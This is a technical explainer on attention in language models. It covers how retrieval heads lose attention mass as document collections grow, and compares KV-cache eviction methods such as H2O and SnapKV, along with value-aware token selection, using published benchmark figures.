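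The six retrieval heads' median mass on the right document fell from 0.82 to 0.0018, a drop of 7.94 nats (the unit of natural logarithms) in log-odds, the logarithm of mass / (1 − mass). By the dilution formula, adding 20 times as many similar documents lowers the log-odds by log 20, or 3.00 nats, which would have left a mass of about 0.19. The other 4.94 nats reflect a fall in the right document's scores relative to the rest. Its highest score before the softmax dropped from 25.31 to 13.86.

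A fall in the right document's own scores changes the ranking of documents within a head, whereas dilution alone would not, because it lowers every document's mass by the same factor. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads gave its highest score to a token of the right document for 33% of queries. With 10,000 documents, the share fell to 8%.

Dilution alone can still affect the answer, because the model receives the weighted sum of the value vectors, not a ranking. The right document's contribution to the layer's output was 91% as long as the whole output with 500 documents, but 1% as long with 10,000. The output itself became only 36% shorter, and it now came mostly from the wrong documents.

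Another version trained in the study multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, which makes the softmax sharper as the collection grows. For a dataset of web searches, the table gives the median mass of the six heads on the right document and the percentage of queries the model answered with the right code.

| Documents | Mass, ordinary softmax | Right code | Mass, sharper softmax | Right code |
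|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.823 | 95.8% | 0.915 | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.478 | 75.2% | 0.625 | 74.5% |
| 2,500 | 0.102 | 43.8% | 0.142 | 49.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.018 | 18.8% | 0.057 | 33.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.019 | 16.5% |

Collection size could explain why mass and accuracy fall together down each column, but not why the two versions differ at the same size. With 10,000 documents, the sharper softmax raised the mass about tenfold and accuracy by 16 points. This brought both close to the ordinary version's figures with 5,000 documents. In these six heads, attention mass is a good guide to whether the model will name the right document, probably because the model has few other ways to find the answer in this task.

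The result comes from one small model, and the six heads were chosen because they carry the retrieval signal, unlike the six sink heads in the same layer.

Selecting heads on long prompts can reduce the drop in ranking score as prompts get longer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues lengthened Llama-3.1-8B's prompts from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens on two search datasets. The score fell from 66.7 to 56.5 with all heads, from 70.1 to 63.9 with QRHeads chosen on the shorter prompts, and from 68.8 to 67.2 with QRHeads chosen on the longer ones.

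### Discarding stored tokens

As a language model writes, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the text, and the model has to read it for every new token. Many methods save memory by discarding the keys and values of tokens that have received little attention, on the assumption that the model won't need them.

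H2O, a method from 2023, adds up the attention each token has received so far and keeps the tokens with the highest totals, along with the most recent ones. This favours early tokens, because more positions can attend to them. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the first can receive attention from all 1,000 positions and the 901st from only 100. The total also includes attention from parts of the prompt that are irrelevant to the answer.

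SnapKV (2024) counts only the attention from tokens at the end of the prompt, on the assumption that the answer's tokens will attend to similar places. For each head, it separately selects which cache entries to keep.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?*, compared several methods that kept only 5% or 10% of the tokens. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 16 long-text tasks, which gives 96 combinations of model, task and memory size. These are the average differences from the full cache:

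| Method | What it changes | Difference in score, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | Attention from the end of the prompt | −1.79 |
| Ada-KV | Memory divided unequally between heads | −3.90 |
| PyramidKV | Memory divided unequally between layers | −4.37 |
| CAKE | Memory allocated layer by layer | −6.30 |
| H2O, corrected for position | Total attention, adjusted for early tokens | −9.47 |
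| H2O | Total attention | −26.60 |

Zhang, Liang and colleagues caution against reading these figures as a general ranking of the methods, but the gap of almost 25 points between H2O and SnapKV is hard to dismiss. Both methods select tokens by attention alone and differ mainly in where they read it from. Dangal and Shakya's warning against discarding tokens by attention fits H2O much better than SnapKV.

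SnapKV's small loss suggests that attention from the end of the prompt is a good guide to which stored tokens the model will need. In 34 of the 96 combinations, SnapKV did at least as well as the full cache. But a passage can shape the answer even if the cache no longer holds any of its tokens. SnapKV selects tokens after the model has processed the whole prompt, so the remaining tokens may contain information copied from the discarded ones.

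### Adding value vectors to the selection

Attention alone is not enough to determine whether a stored token would change the output. In 2024, Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe proposed multiplying a token's attention by the size of its value vector. CAOTE (2025) estimates the error that discarding a token would cause in the attention output.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues apply the second idea to blocks of tokens. If a block has mass a in some head, discarding it makes the remaining weights grow by a factor of 1/(1 − a), so that they sum to 1 again. The head's output then changes by

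[a / (1 − a)] × (o − μ)

where o is the original output and μ is the average of the block's value vectors, weighted by attention. This is the earlier deletion formula for whole vectors instead of projections on one answer. Blocks get a higher score the longer this vector is.

For example, removing a block with a mass of 0.10 whose average value is 0.5 away from the output would change the output by 0.06. Removing a block with a mass of 0.05 whose average value is 3 away would change it by 0.16. A method that uses attention alone would keep the first block, while one that also considers values would keep the second.

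To isolate the effect of the value vectors, Zhang, Liang and colleagues replaced SnapKV's score with this one but kept SnapKV's memory size and reading positions. The average gain was only about 0.2 percentage points, and the new score was better in 58% of the combinations. Adding it to the methods that divide memory differently improved PyramidKV by 0.84 points, CAKE by 0.30 and Ada-KV by 0.15.

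One reason for the small gains is that different methods keep mostly the same tokens and differ only in those near the cutoff. Value vectors can also make little difference when they are similar in length, as Mudarisov and colleagues found for ordinary tokens within a head.

The gain depended on whether SnapKV had lost accuracy. In the 62 combinations where it scored below the full cache, the new score improved the result 73% of the time, by an average of 0.54 points. In the other 34, the new score helped 32% of the time and lowered the result by an average of 0.44 points.

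Chance alone would produce some of this pattern. If SnapKV does badly by chance on a sample of questions, it will score below the full cache, and almost any alternative will look better on the same sample. Zhang, Liang and colleagues checked for this by classifying the combinations on one half of the questions and measuring the gain and loss on the other. The gain shrank to 0.32 points, with a confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.55, and the loss shrank to 0.20 points, with an interval that included zero.

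Value-aware selection did worst on tasks where several pieces of evidence depend on each other, as in code or sets of records. Even where SnapKV had already lost accuracy on such tasks, value-aware selection lowered the result by another 0.59 points on average, although this covers only seven combinations. On the other tasks where SnapKV had lost accuracy, value-aware selection raised the result by 0.69 points. Both methods score each piece separately, so they can keep half of a record and discard the half needed to use it.
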